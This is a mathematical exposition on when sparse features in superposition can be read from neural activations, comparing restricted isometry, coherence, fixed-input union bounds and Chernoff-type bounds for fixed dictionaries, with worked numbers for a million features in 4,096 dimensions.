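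To see why random dictionaries satisfy such conditions, fix a support T with k features and let A_T be the d × k matrix of their directions. The singular values of A_T include the smallest and largest factors by which it can stretch a vector. Suppose that the entries are independent normal variables with variance 1/d, so that the columns have lengths close to 1. According to *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (2010), the expected values of the smallest and largest singular values then lie between 1 − √(k/d) and 1 + √(k/d). Changing the entries of A_T moves a singular value by at most the length of the change, and functions of normal variables with this property concentrate sharply. The result is

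P(some singular value lies outside 1 ± (√(k/d) + s)) ≤ 2 exp(−ds²/2)

For 20 features in 4,096 dimensions, √(k/d) is only 0.07. Coherence gives a much weaker result. By Gershgorin's theorem, the squared singular values of A_T (the eigenvalues of A_TᵀA_T) lie within (k − 1)μ of 1, and (k − 1)μ is about 2.4 in the running example. This estimate assumes that the overlaps never cancel.

There are at most (em/k)^k supports of size k. By the union bound, the probability that any of them fails is at most

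2 exp(k ln(em/k) − ds²/2)

The number of supports contributes a term proportional to k, and the tail contributes one proportional to d, so a width of order k log(m/k)/s² is enough for every support to succeed at once. No decoder can improve on the k log(m/k) rate if it must also handle inputs that are only approximately sparse. *Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery* (2011) proves this even for random matrices that only need to succeed on each input with constant probability.

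In the running example, with normal entries, the bound applies to the difference between any two inputs with at most 20 active features. With probability at least 99%, the activations of all such pairs are at least 0.43 times as far apart as the inputs. The activations therefore determine all the feature values, although finding them by trying every support would be infeasible. The guarantee for ℓ1 minimisation requires a larger width, as the table shows.

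| Active features k | Linear readout, random directions, error below 1/2 | Linear readout, mutually unbiased bases, error below 1/2 | ℓ1 minimisation, random directions, exact recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6,400 | 4,096 | 10,300 |
| 20 | 103,000 | 4,096 | 37,000 |
| 100 | 2,600,000 | 65,536 | 161,000 |

*Widths at which these arguments guarantee success on every input, for a million features. The random constructions fail with probability at most 1%. Smaller widths may also work.*

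When the number of active features rises from 20 to 100, the width that random directions need grows 25-fold with linear readouts and 4.4-fold with ℓ1 minimisation. When few features are active, the constants affect the required width more than the growth rates do, and at these sizes the designed directions need the least width.

### Why one linear readout cannot use this

Restricted isometry also bounds interference, but the bound is too weak for a single readout. Let T be the support and i an inactive feature. The overlaps of a_i with the active directions are entries of the matrix AᵀA − I restricted to these k + 1 features, and this matrix stretches vectors by at most ρ_(k+1). So

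|interference| ≤ ρ_(k+1) ‖x‖ ≤ ρ_(k+1) √k

The last step holds because a vector of k values, each of size at most 1, has length at most √k. To keep the interference below ε this way, we need ρ_(k+1) to be about ε/√k. The width for a given ρ is of order k log(m/k)/ρ², so substituting ε/√k for ρ gives k² log(m/k)/ε² again.

The extra factor of k arises because restricted isometry bounds the error relative to the length of the whole input, which can be √k, while the error in a readout must be small relative to one feature of size 1. An error that is small relative to the whole input may fall almost entirely on one feature.

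Large interference can't fall on many inactive features, though. If ρ_2k is below √2 − 1 and s inactive features, with s at most k, each have interference of magnitude above 1/2, the squares of these errors add up to more than s/4 but at most ρ_2k² k, so s is below 0.69k. If there were more than k such features, we could apply the same argument to any k of them and reach a contradiction. With 20 active features and a width of 37,000, at most 13 of the nearly one million inactive features can have interference above 1/2, whatever the input. A width linear in k is enough to keep bad readings rare on every input, and the width has to grow as k² only when we allow no bad readings at all.

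The same gap appears in decoders that start from linear readings. Orthogonal matching pursuit finds active features one at a time, starting with the feature that has the largest tied reading. *Random Sampling of Sparse Trigonometric Polynomials II* studies this method for random samples of signals made of k frequencies. If the number of samples is at most a constant times k^(3/2), then with high probability there is some signal for which the first choice is wrong. Thresholding the readings succeeds with a number of samples linear in k, but only for a signal fixed before the samples are drawn.

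For a dictionary that wasn't generated randomly, restricted isometry is hard to establish, and the standard method is the Gershgorin estimate ρ_k ≤ (k − 1)μ. *The road to deterministic matrices with the restricted isometry property* (2012) explains that the Welch bound limits this method to k of order √d, even for dictionaries with the least possible coherence. *Explicit Matrices with the Restricted Isometry Property* (2014) calls this limit the square-root bottleneck and notes that random matrices allow k to be nearly proportional to d. *Explicit restricted isometries with k = m^(2/3−o(1))* (2026), where m is the width, shows that a method using only the absolute values of the overlaps can exceed the limit, which researchers had long believed impossible, and raises k to nearly d^(2/3) for an explicit construction. Decoders that solve for all active features can benefit from this progress,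 but linear readouts can't, because Garg and colleagues' lower bound keeps k near √d, up to logarithmic factors, for any dictionary.

### Twenty active features in 4,096 dimensions

In the running example of a million random directions, with μ ≈ 0.125 and k = 20 active features, the bound kμ is about 2.5, which is too large to be useful for reading a feature of size 1.

The bound of 2.5 is partly so large because it treats every overlap as if it were as large as the largest one. We can avoid this by applying the union bound directly to sums of overlaps. Vompa shows that, for an input fixed in advance, the interference on a given feature exceeds ε in absolute value with probability at most 2 exp(−dε²/(2k)). A union bound over all features, supports and choices of signs then gives a worst-case bound of 1.6 instead of 2.5, still with probability at least 99%.

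No sharper analysis can bring this bound below 1, because almost every feature has sparse inputs that cause more interference than that. We can approximate a typical feature's overlaps with all the others as normal variables with standard deviation 1/64. If the 20 features with the largest overlaps in absolute value are active, and each has value +1 or −1 to match the sign of its overlap, the interference is about 1.4. It is still about 1.35 if feature values can't be negative. Seven active features are enough to push it past 1/2.

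These inputs are extremely unusual, since constructing one requires finding the few features that interfere most with one readout. For an input chosen without regard to the dictionary, the typical interference is √20/64, or about 0.07.

The union bound also explains the k². The exponent dε²/(2k) in the failure probability for one input must exceed the logarithm of the number of inputs. With about (em/k)^k supports, that logarithm is of order k log(m/k), so d must be of order k² log(m/k)/ε². For a single input, only the m readouts have to succeed, so the logarithm is ln m and a width of order k log m/ε² is enough.

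## Bounds that hold for almost every random dictionary

A width of order k log m is enough when we fix the input first and then draw the feature directions independently and uniformly at random. Vompa's theorem proves this for any support of at most k features and any distribution of values between −1 and 1, as long as neither depends on the dictionary. The values can all be positive, because the cancellation comes from the directions. A random direction is as likely to be a_j as −a_j, so each overlap is equally likely to be positive or negative.

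### Deriving the bound

Take one feature i and its tied readout. Its interference is

I_i = Σ x_j U_j, with U_j = ⟨a_i, a_j⟩, summed over the active features j other than i

With a_i and the values x_j fixed, the U_j are independent because the other directions are independent of one another. Each U_j has the same distribution as one coordinate of a random unit vector, which is symmetric about zero with variance 1/d. The variance of I_i is therefore Σ x_j²/d, which is at most k/d.

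The variance of I_i gives only weak control over rare large values. The proof needs the stronger property that I_i is subgaussian, meaning its tails are no heavier than a normal variable's. A variable X is subgaussian with variance proxy v if E[exp(λX)] ≤ exp(λ²v/2) for every λ, where E denotes the average. The two sides are equal when X is normal with mean zero and variance v.

To show that U_j has variance proxy 1/d, we need its even moments. Vompa finds them by counting pairings, but a comparison with normal variables is quicker. Let g be a vector of d independent standard normal variables, and let R be its length. The first coordinate of g is R times the first coordinate of a random unit vector, and the two factors are independent. So

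E[U_j^(2r)] = E[g_1^(2r)]/E[R^(2r)] = (1 · 3 ⋯ (2r − 1))/(d(d + 2) ⋯ (d + 2r − 2)) ≤ (2r)!/(2^r r! d^r)

The last step replaces each factor in the denominator with d. The odd moments are zero by symmetry. Inserting the even ones into the power series of the exponential gives

E[exp(λU_j)] ≤ Σ (λ²/(2d))^r/r! = exp(λ²/(2d)), summed over r from 0

Because the terms of I_i are independent, the averages multiply and the variance proxies add:

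E[exp(λI_i)] ≤ exp(λ² Σ x_j²/(2d)) ≤ exp(λ²k/(2d))

The rest follows the proof of Hoeffding's inequality. The probability that I_i reaches ε is at most exp(λ²k/(2d) − λε), and λ = dε/k makes this smallest. Doubling the result to include large negative interference gives

P(|I_i| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−dε²/(2k))

The right-hand side doesn't depend on a_i or on the values, so the bound still holds when they vary at random. By the union bound, the probability that any of the m features has interference of ε or more is at most 2m exp(−dε²/(2k)). Setting this equal to δ gives the width that is enough, or the error at a given width:

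d = (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)  or  ε = √(2k ln(2m/δ)/d)

### Earlier versions of the result

The same bound appeared in work on hyperdimensional computing before Vompa. This method gives each symbol a random vector, represents a set by the sum of its members' vectors, and tests whether a symbol belongs to the set by comparing an inner product with a threshold. In *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing*, Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing (2020) prove that for vectors of random signs, the probability that some absent symbol has crosstalk of ε or more is at most 2m exp(−dε²/(2k)). They call this a pointwise guarantee and contrast it with a uniform one, which limits the set to far fewer than √d members. They also credit several earlier authors with finding the linear growth in k through the central limit theorem, which gives only an approximation at finite width, not a bound. Vompa's version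 also covers arbitrary feature values, the readings of active features, and noise.

In an older compressed sensing paper, *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions on Sparsity Pattern Recovery*, Fletcher, Rangan and Goyal (2008) analyse a decoder that computes every tied reading and selects the k largest in absolute value. If the active values are equal and noise is negligible, the decoder finds the right support with probability tending to 1 once the width exceeds 8k ln(m − k) by any fixed percentage. Vompa's formula has the same constant at ε = 1/2, where 2/ε² = 8.

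### Twenty active features, and a hundred

In the running example of a million features in 4,096 dimensions, with δ = 0.01, ln(2m/δ) is about 19.1. With 20 active features, the bound on the error is 0.43. The readout is then at least 0.57 for a feature with value 1 and at most 0.43 for an absent one, so with probability at least 99%, a threshold of 0.5 separates active from absent features across all million. The bound stays below 0.5 for up to 26 active features, while the coherence bound kμ stays below 0.5 only for up to 3.

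With 100 active features the bound is 0.97, so the readout of an active feature could be as low as 0.03, which makes the guarantee useless. The typical interference, √(k/d), is 0.16. The bound is larger than this by a factor of √(2 ln(2m/δ)), about 6.2, regardless of the number of active features.

Most of this factor comes from covering a million features at once. For a single feature, the logarithm would be ln(2/δ) and the bound would fall to 0.51. With 100 active features, a threshold of 0.5 is 3.2 times the typical interference. A normal variable exceeds 3.2 standard deviations in about one draw in 1,500. That would seldom matter for one feature, but among a million it produces about 690 false positives on a typical input, nearly seven times the number of active features.

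A sharper proof couldn't extend the guarantee to 100 active features. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact joint distribution of the readings for a dictionary with normal entries, when k features chosen uniformly at random have value 1. Given the activations, the readings of the inactive features are independent normal variables with equal variance, and the union bound is nearly exact for rare independent events. The paper proves that, as k and m/k both grow, a threshold at 0.5 fails with probability tending to 1 if the width is below 8k ln(m − k) by any fixed percentage. For 100 active features among a million, this bound is about 11,000.

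The same distinction came up in an online forum. A post about superposition used √(8 ln m/d), a limit on the overlap of every pair, as the typical overlap, and concluded that fewer than d/(8 ln m) features can be active at once. A commenter replied that the typical overlap of random directions is 1/√d, which raises the limit to fewer than d active features. The poster accepted this but was unsure which overlap matters. Both matter, for different purposes. Below the commenter's limit, a feature's signal exceeds its typical interference. For reading all m features with a threshold at 0.5, the result of Li and colleagues gives a limit of d/(8 ln m) to leading order. This matches the post's formula, although the post's 8 came from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma.

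Fixing the input first also helps decoders that solve for all active features together, but it helps linear readouts more. *Nonuniform Sparse Recovery with Subgaussian Matrices* (Ayaz and Rauhut, 2010) shows that for one fixed input, ℓ1 minimisation needs a width of about 2k ln(3m/δ) when k and m are large. This is roughly a quarter of the width that linear readouts need at ε = 1/2.

| Active features k | Linear readout, every input | Linear readout, one fixed input | ℓ1 minimisation, every input | ℓ1 minimisation, one fixed input |
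|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6,400 | 765 | 10,300 | 300 |
| 20 | 103,000 | 3,060 | 37,000 | 980 |
| 100 | 2,600,000 | 15,300 | 161,000 | 4,340 |

*Widths that are enough for a million features with random directions, with failure probability at most 1%. Linear readouts have an error below 1/2, and ℓ1 minimisation recovers the values exactly.*

For ℓ1 minimisation, the rate was already close to linear in k, so fixing the input mainly improves the constants. For linear readouts, fixing the input removes a factor of k, and the required width at 100 active features falls by a factor of 170.

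### False positives, misses and noise

Vompa bounds the failure probability separately for inactive and active features, and the total is at most

2(m − k) exp(−dε²/(2k)) + 2k exp(−dε²/(2(k − 1)))

The first part covers false positives and the second covers misses. An active feature has one fewer interfering term, but this hardly matters when k is large. The two parts differ mainly because a million readings can produce a false positive, while only k can produce a miss. With 20 active features and ε = 0.5, the first part is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ and the second about 8 × 10⁻¹¹.

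A threshold above 0.5 makes use of this imbalance. With 100 active features in 4,096 dimensions, a normal approximation suggests that raising the threshold to 0.72 would cut the expected number of errors from about 690 to about 6, roughly two false positives and four misses. Li and colleagues find that the best common threshold lowers the required width from 8k ln(m − k) to

2k(√(ln k) + √(ln(m − k)))²

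With 100 active features among a million, the required dimension falls from about 11,000 to about 6,900, so even the best threshold leaves errors in 4,096 dimensions.

Weakly active features are harder to detect, but they interfere less. If the smallest active value is x_min, an error bound below x_min/2 guarantees that some threshold separates active from inactive features, so halving x_min quadruples the width that the bound requires. The derivation replaced Σ x_j² with k only in its last steps, and keeping the sum gives a smaller bound when most of the active values are below 1. If 100 active features all had the value 0.5, the bound would fall from 0.97 to 0.48, but guaranteeing detection would then require an error below 0.25. Fletcher and colleagues combine the two effects in a ratio, with the required width growing with the average squared active value divided by the smallest squared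 active value.

Observation noise adds a vector z to the activations and therefore ⟨a_i, z⟩ to each reading. Suppose the coordinates of z are independent normal variables with standard deviation σ and don't depend on the dictionary. Because a_i has length 1, the noise in each reading also has standard deviation σ, at any width. Vompa's theorem splits the allowed error between noise and interference and applies a union bound to each. For fixed ε and δ, σ can then be of order 1/√(log m).

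But independent errors seldom reach their extremes together, and for normal noise we can add the variance proxies before applying the union bound, which gives an error of

ε = √(2(k/d + σ²) ln(2m/δ))

With 20 active features and an error limit of 0.5, this allows σ up to about 0.04, compared with about 0.01 if we split the error. The larger limit corresponds to a noise vector of length 2.6, more than half the length of the signal. Vompa observes the same tradeoff in simulations, where lower interference leaves more room for noise.

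### Simulations

Vompa generated dictionaries and sparse inputs to test how closely the theory predicts failure rates. Each trial set k features, chosen uniformly at random, to 1 and added no noise. The tests covered k from 2 to 24, dictionaries of 512 to 4,096 features, widths from 64 to 512 and error limits from 0.1 to 0.9, with 40,000 trials for every combination.

The prediction kept the union bound over features but replaced the exponential tail bound with an approximation to the normal tail, which is somewhat smaller than that bound. Vompa compared the prediction with the observed failure rate only where at least 100 trials had failed, so that chance would alter the observed rate by no more than about 10%. As failures became rarer, the observed rate approached the prediction. However, the union bound overcounted when k was 2, because one large overlap spoils the readings of both active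 features and the bound counts this event twice.

The main comparison used directions with random-sign coordinates, and coordinates drawn from normal and Laplace distributions gave similar results. Directions with Laplace coordinates aren't uniformly distributed even after rescaling to length 1, so exact uniformity doesn't seem essential. Fletcher and colleagues had earlier run 1,000 trials per setting with 100 features, and found that their predicted width matched the width at which the success rate dropped below about 99.5%.

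These tests support the approximation at small sizes and at failure rates of 0.25% or more. In the running example, the same approximation with δ = 0.01 would allow about 31 active features instead of 26, so the proved bound is not far from the expected behaviour. Because the simulations draw both the directions and the active features at random, they can't show whether a trained network behaves this way. Vompa calls the connection to language models speculative.

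### One dictionary and many inputs

The failure probability δ refers to the draw of the dictionary, and to the draw of the input if that is random too. A network has one dictionary, though, and has to read many inputs with it. The two kinds of guarantee differ in the order of their quantifiers:

- Uniform: P(A succeeds on every input) ≥ 1 − δ
- Fixed input: for every input x, P(A succeeds on x) ≥ 1 − δ

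*A note on reductions between compressed sensing guarantees* (2016) gives the common names for the two kinds of guarantee, "for all" and "for each". Ayaz and Rauhut explain that under a "for each" guarantee, the small set of failing dictionaries can differ from one input to the next. For example, with 100 dictionaries and 100 inputs, dictionary 1 could fail only on input 1, dictionary 2 only on input 2, and so on. Each input would then succeed on 99% of the dictionaries, even though every dictionary fails on one input.

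Markov's inequality turns the fixed-input guarantee into one about single dictionaries. Choose a distribution of inputs without looking at the dictionary, and let f(A) be the fraction of these inputs on which dictionary A fails. The average of f(A) over random dictionaries is the overall probability that a random dictionary fails on a random input. This is at most δ, because the probability is at most δ for each input separately. A nonnegative quantity reaches η with probability at most its average divided by η, so

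P(f(A) ≥ η) ≤ δ/η

For 20 active features and an error limit of 0.5, δ is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. With η = 0.001, at least 98% of random dictionaries therefore fail on fewer than one input in 1,000. Stronger guarantees require little extra width, because the width depends on δ only logarithmically. Reducing δ from 0.01 to 10⁻⁵ requires about 36% more width.

The inputs can have any correlations between features because the randomness here is in the directions. Even if "Christmas" and "December" appear together in every text, their directions are still drawn independently. Results that take their randomness from the support are more limited, since the supports of many natural signals are not uniformly random (*Mathematics of Data Science*, 2026).

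Markov's inequality still allows a dictionary to fail on some inputs. With 20 active features, a failure rate of one in 1,000 could mean failure on 4 × 10⁹⁸ supports. To rule out every failure, η would have to be smaller than one over the number of supports, and δ smaller still, which brings back the k² requirement. These failures matter if someone chooses inputs after inspecting the weights.

The theorem also does not cover trained weights. Training fits the directions to the same kind of inputs that the network later receives, so the dictionary and the input are no longer independent.

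A rough calculation shows that the bound tolerates little departure from randomness. Suppose training makes no set of dictionary–input pairs more than M times as likely as independent random draws would. The failure probability is then at most Mδ. With 20 active features and an error limit of 0.5, keeping this below 1% requires M to be less than about 650. Fixing the signs of ten of the dictionary's four billion coordinates would make M equal to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Trained dictionaries may still stay within the error limit, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

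A guarantee for trained weights must treat the dictionary as fixed and the inputs as random. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) prove such a guarantee for suitable low-coherence dictionaries when the set of active features is random. It allows up to order d/log m active features, compared with order √(d/log m) when a Gaussian dictionary must handle every possible set of active features.

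## Fixed weights and random inputs

A bound that treats the dictionary as fixed and the inputs as random requires assumptions about how often features are active, but not about how training produced the weights.

In the simplest model, features are active independently of one another. Feature j is active on a fraction p_j of inputs, and its value when active, v_j, lies between 0 and 1. The interference on feature i is still I_i = Σ g_ij x_j, summed over all j ≠ i, but now the overlaps are constants and only the x_j vary. The average of x_j is p_j E[v_j], and its variance is at most the average of its square, p_j E[v_j²]. Variances of independent terms add up, so

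mean of I_i = Σ p_j E[v_j] g_ij

variance of I_i ≤ Σ p_j E[v_j²] g_ij² = V

If every feature has the same rate p = k/m, then k features are active on average. V is then at most k times the mean-square coherence of feature i. In the running example of a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, with 20 features active on average, V is about 20/4,096, or 0.0049. The interference typically deviates from its mean by √V, or about 0.07, which is the same as the typical deviation for random directions and a fixed input.

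When features are active at different rates, the frequent ones matter most. A single feature that is active on 10% of inputs and has an overlap of 0.1 adds about 0.001 to V, a fifth as much as the million rare features combined.

### Bounding a million readouts at once

Chebyshev's inequality turns the variance into a tail bound:

P(|I_i − mean| ≥ t) ≤ V/t²

At t = 0.5 this is about 2%, which may be good enough for one feature. But the union bound multiplies it by a million, so t would have to be about 700 to keep the total failure probability at 1%.

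Covering so many features requires a tail that falls exponentially. Hoeffding's inequality has one, but it uses only the range of each term and ignores how rarely the term is nonzero. It allows for every feature being active half the time, and gives an error bound of 48. Bernstein's inequality uses the variance, together with the largest overlap M in row i of the overlap table:

P(|I_i − mean| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−t²/(2V + 2Mt/3))

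The row's weighted sum, weighted sum of squares and largest entry are therefore enough to give a bound. With M = 0.125, the limit on the coherence of the random dictionary, the error bound for all million features is 1.7, which is still too large to be useful. Without the term 2Mt/3, it would be 0.43, the figure that Vompa's formula gives for random directions. The error bound would fall below 0.5 only if M were under 0.01, but the Welch bound requires some pair of features to overlap by at least 0.0156.

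Bernstein's bound is so high because much worse rows can have the same three numbers. A row with 15,625 overlaps of size 0.125 and zeros everywhere else has the same V and M. If those overlaps are positive, eight active features among the 15,625 are enough to produce interference of 1. Bennett's inequality, the sharpest exponential bound that uses only the variance and the largest term, still gives 0.99.

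A random dictionary has few overlaps anywhere near 0.125, and a Chernoff bound can make use of this because it takes every entry of the row into account. As in the proof of Hoeffding's inequality, P(I_i ≥ t) is at most exp(−λt) times the average of exp(λI_i), for any λ > 0. That average is a product with one factor per feature. Since x_j is zero with probability 1 − p_j, its factor is

1 + p_j(E[exp(λg_ij v_j)] − 1) ≤ exp(p_j(E[exp(λg_ij v_j)] − 1))

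and therefore

P(I_i ≥ t) ≤ exp(−λt + Σ p_j(E[exp(λg_ij v_j)] − 1))

For a trained dictionary, a computer can evaluate the sum from the weights and find the best λ numerically, although doing this for every row takes a lot of computation. In the running example, if active features have value 1 and we approximate the overlaps in a row by normal variables with standard deviation 1/64, the sum is 20(exp(λ²/8,192) − 1). The best λ is then about 63, and the error bound for all million features is 0.50.

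| Bound | What it uses from the row | Error bound, one feature | Error bound, all million features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev | Variance | 0.70 | 700 |
| Bernstein | Variance and largest overlap | 0.54 | 1.7 |
| Chernoff | Every overlap | 0.24 | 0.50 |

*Deviations from the mean that at least 99% of inputs stay within, with 20 of a million features active on average.*

The Chernoff bound applies to a single dictionary and a stated distribution of inputs, so it requires no averaging over dictionaries. If exactly 20 features were active, chosen uniformly at random, the same method would give 0.43. The bound here is higher because features activate independently, so the number of active features varies. The inputs that contribute most to the bound have about 33 active features, whose overlaps with the readout average about +0.015.

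A pair of near-duplicate features can make the exponential bounds much looser. An overlap of 0.9 in a row barely changes V, because the other feature is active on only one input in 50,000, but it raises Bernstein's bound from 1.7 to more than 11. We can avoid this by leaving the large overlap out of the sum and adding the other feature's activation rate to the failure probability. If we allow this to add 1% to the failure probability, we can leave out the overlaps of 250 such pairs across the whole dictionary. If every feature had a near-duplicate, each active feature would make its near-duplicate look present, and almost every input would actually fail.

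### The offset from features that are never negative

These bounds limit how far the interference deviates from its mean. If features are equally likely to be positive and negative, the mean is zero. If they are never negative, the mean is Σ p_j E[v_j] g_ij, a constant offset in the readout.

With random directions, the offset in the running example is typically only about 0.0003, because positive and negative overlaps nearly cancel over a million features. If all the directions shared a small component that added 0.01 to every overlap, each readout would have an offset of 20 × 0.01 = 0.2. With 100 active features instead of 20, the offset would be 1, as large as the signal.

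A bias can remove the offset, which for feature i equals the inner product of a_i with the network's average activation vector, apart from the feature's own small contribution p_i E[v_i]. Subtracting the average activation vector from h therefore removes the offset from every readout without shrinking the signal. The number of active features still varies, which raises the typical deviation from 0.07 to 0.083 in the example with the common component. A bias set for inputs that activate 20 features also removes only half of the offset on a type of text that activates 40, where the offset is 0.4.

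Neither the coherence nor the mean-square coherence can detect an offset, since both ignore signs. Take a random dictionary and reverse every direction whose overlap with a_1 is negative. Both numbers stay the same, but now all the overlaps in row 1 are positive and feature 1 has an offset of about 0.25. Compressed sensing has a separate measure for this, the average coherence:

ν = max over i of |Σ g_ij|/(m − 1), summed over j ≠ i

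With equal rates and active values of 1, no offset exceeds kν. *Sparse Signal Processing with Frame Theory* (2012) describes average coherence as a measure of how well the directions are spread over the sphere, while ordinary coherence compares them in pairs.

Mixon, Bajwa and Calderbank (2011), in *Frame Coherence and Sparse Signal Processing*, give a simple way to lower ν by reversing directions. Go through the dictionary once, keep a running sum of the directions, and give each new direction whichever sign makes the sum shorter. This adds at most 1 to the squared length of the sum at each step, so the final sum S has length at most √m. The overlaps in row i add up to ⟨a_i, S⟩ − 1, and hence

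ν ≤ (√m + 1)/(m − 1) = 1/(√m − 1)

For a million features this is 0.001, which limits every offset to 0.02 when 20 features are active. In a small example with ten directions in five dimensions, Mixon and colleagues reduced ν from 0.38 to 0.16. Someone analysing a trained network can't change signs this way, because when feature values are never negative, the sign of each direction is part of what the network has learned. Training could in principle find signs that reduce ν, or learn a bias instead.

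Average coherence also removes the need for random signs in some theorems. If the k nonzero values are arbitrary and only their positions are random, the mean interference on an inactive feature is the average overlap in its row times the sum of the values. This product is at most kν in size. Later work by Bajwa and coauthors, cited in *Two are better than one*, allows arbitrary values, unlike the guarantees of Tropp and of Candès and Plan. That work analyses one-step thresholding, which computes all the tied readings and keeps the large ones, and it permits k of order d/log m.

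The condition behind this result, which Mixon and colleagues call the strong coherence property, is

μ ≤ 1/(164 ln m) and ν ≤ μ/√d

For a million features, μ must be below 0.00044. The Welch bound then requires a width of at least 837,000, so the theorem covers no realistic layer with that many features, even though its rate is good.

### Sets of active features that are nearly orthonormal

The statistical restricted isometry property requires most sets of k feature directions, rather than all of them, to be nearly orthonormal. Barg, Mazumdar and Wang (2015), in *Restricted isometry property of random subdictionaries*, define it for a support T chosen uniformly at random from all sets of k features. If A_T is the matrix of the active directions, the property is

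P(‖A_TᵀA_T − I‖ ≥ ρ) < δ

where ‖·‖ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The matrix A_TᵀA_T − I contains the overlaps between active features, and multiplying it by their values gives the interference on each of them. When the norm is below ρ, the root-mean-square interference over the active features is therefore below ρ, whatever their values between −1 and 1. Inactive features need a separate condition.

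The deterministic Gershgorin estimate, (k − 1)μ, limits k to order √d. For dictionaries whose rows are perpendicular and of equal length, known as tight frames, Tropp, in *On the conditioning of random subdictionaries*, proves that a random set of k columns satisfies

E‖A_TᵀA_T − I‖ ≤ C√(μ²k ln(k + 1))

provided that m is at least 2d and the right-hand side is below 1. With μ = 1/√d, this allows k of order d/log d. For general dictionaries, Tropp shows that the norm is at least ρ with probability at most k^(−s), for any s ≥ 1 that satisfies

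√(sμ²k ln(k + 1)) + (k/m)‖A‖² ≤ cρ

where c is a constant. The spectral norm ‖A‖ measures how evenly the dictionary as a whole covers the space, and ‖A‖² is at least m/d, with equality for tight frames.

Two copies of the same orthonormal basis show why the theorem must also depend on μ. They form a tight frame, and their mean-square coherence, 1/(2d − 1), is the lowest the Welch bound allows. But each direction has an exact duplicate, so a random set of k features contains about k²/(4d) duplicate pairs on average, or one pair for k = 128 in 4,096 dimensions. Tropp's theorem correctly gives no guarantee here because μ is 1.

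Barg and colleagues weaken the condition on μ by adding one on the mean-square coherence. Let q be the largest mean-square coherence of any feature, and let δ be smaller than both 1/k and e^(1 − 1/ln 2), which is about 0.64. The statistical restricted isometry property then holds if

kμ⁴ ≤ (1/ln²(1/δ)) · min{(1 − a)²b²/(32 ln(2k) ln(e/δ)), c²}

kq ≤ ab/ln(1/δ)

for some constants a, b and c between 0 and 1 with

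√b + √(2ab) + √c + (2k/m)‖A‖² ≤ ρ/(6√2 e^(1/4))

The printed theorem has √a as the first term of the last condition, but the substitutions in its proof give √b. The coherence μ appears to the fourth power, so it can be much larger than 1/√k, up to about k^(−1/4) ignoring logarithmic factors, but the average squared overlap must be small in every row.

Barg and colleagues say that a width of order k is enough for many standard dictionaries, whereas Tropp's theorems require order k log m or k log k. However, their exact conditions require a slightly larger width. Since δ is below 1/k, ln(1/δ) is above ln k, so q must be below 1/(k ln k). When m is much larger than d, q is about 1/d at best, so the width must be at least of order k log k. They derive this same rate for their own example, dictionaries built from Delsarte–Goethals codes with coherence d^(−1/3).

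None of these theorems gives a useful guarantee for the running example. Tropp estimates C at about 12, so for 20 active features in 4,096 dimensions the bound is 1.5 even with the smallest possible coherence, while the deterministic estimate is 0.3. When μ = 1/√d, Tropp's bound on the average is smaller than the deterministic one only above about 1,000 active features, and with that many, the width must be about a million for either bound to be below 1. With ρ = 1/2 and 20 active features among a million, the conditions of Barg and colleagues require a width of more than 140,000. *Coherence-Based Performance Guarantees of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2012) states a version due to Candès and Plan with explicit constants, but for a million features it never applies to more than three active features.

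The problem comes from the constants rather than the dictionaries. For a matrix with normal entries in 4,096 dimensions, the singular-value bound for a fixed support implies that 20 columns fail the property at ρ = 1/2 with probability below 10⁻²¹. By Markov's inequality, all but one in a billion such dictionaries therefore fail on fewer than one support in 10¹². *On U-Statistics and Compressed Sensing I* (2012) shows that, if the columns are independent and there are enough of them, the fraction of supports in a single dictionary that satisfy the property is close to the probability that one small random matrix satisfies it. But this argument also relies on random weights. For a trained dictionary, one could estimate the fraction by sampling supports.

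Special structure can give much better constants. Calderbank, Howard and Jafarpour (2009), in *Construction of a Large Class of Deterministic Sensing Matrices*, use a weaker definition, in which the dictionary only has to preserve the length of most sparse vectors, rather than of every vector on most supports. They require three things of the matrix before rescaling its columns to length 1:

- its rows are perpendicular, and the entries of each row add up to zero;
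- its columns form a group under entry-by-entry multiplication;
- the entries of each column other than the all-ones column add up to at most d^(1 − η/2) in absolute value.

The group property makes the inner product of any two columns equal the sum of some third column, so the last condition means that μ is at most d^(−η/2). Each row sums to zero, so the feature directions also add up to zero. Their average overlap is therefore only −1/(m − 1), which leaves practically no offset.

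If η is above 1/2, k is below 1 + (m − 1)ρ and d is at least (Ck log m/ρ²)^(1/η) for some constant C, Calderbank and colleagues prove that ‖Ax‖² is within a factor 1 ± ρ of ‖x‖², and that no other k-sparse vector produces the same activations. The probability of failure is at most

2 exp(−(ρ − (k − 1)/(m − 1))² d^η/(8k))

Discrete chirps, for example, are complex vectors that exist for every prime width and qualify with η = 1. A width of 4,093 gives 16.8 million directions. For 20 active features and ρ = 1/2, the part of the theorem about lengths, which doesn't depend on the unspecified C, gives a failure probability of about 0.3%.

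Their proof chooses the active features one at a time and bounds how much each choice can change ‖Ax‖². We can apply the same method to a single readout. Replacing one active feature by another changes the interference by at most 2μ, apart from a correction of order k/m, so

P(|I_i − mean| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−t²/(2kμ²))

For a dictionary with coherence 1/√d, such as one from mutually unbiased bases, this is the same as Vompa's bound, except that the weights are fixed and the support is random. With 100 active features in 4,096 dimensions, the error bound for a million features is 0.97, compared with a worst case of 1.56. The random dictionary's coherence is eight times larger, which makes the bound useless, so we need the Chernoff calculation.

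### Random signs

If the signs of the feature values are random, the support can be arbitrary. Schnass and Vandergheynst, in *Average Performance Analysis for Thresholding*, fix the dictionary, the support and the absolute values, and let only the signs vary. Let B² be the largest sum of squared overlaps between one feature and k others, and r the ratio of the smallest active value to the largest, both in absolute value. They prove that the k largest readings in absolute value belong to the k active features, except with probability at most

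2m exp(−cr²/(8B²))

with c = 1/16 for signs of ±1. Hoeffding's inequality improves c to 1. Since B² is at most kμ², a dictionary with coherence 1/√d can again have k of order d/log m.

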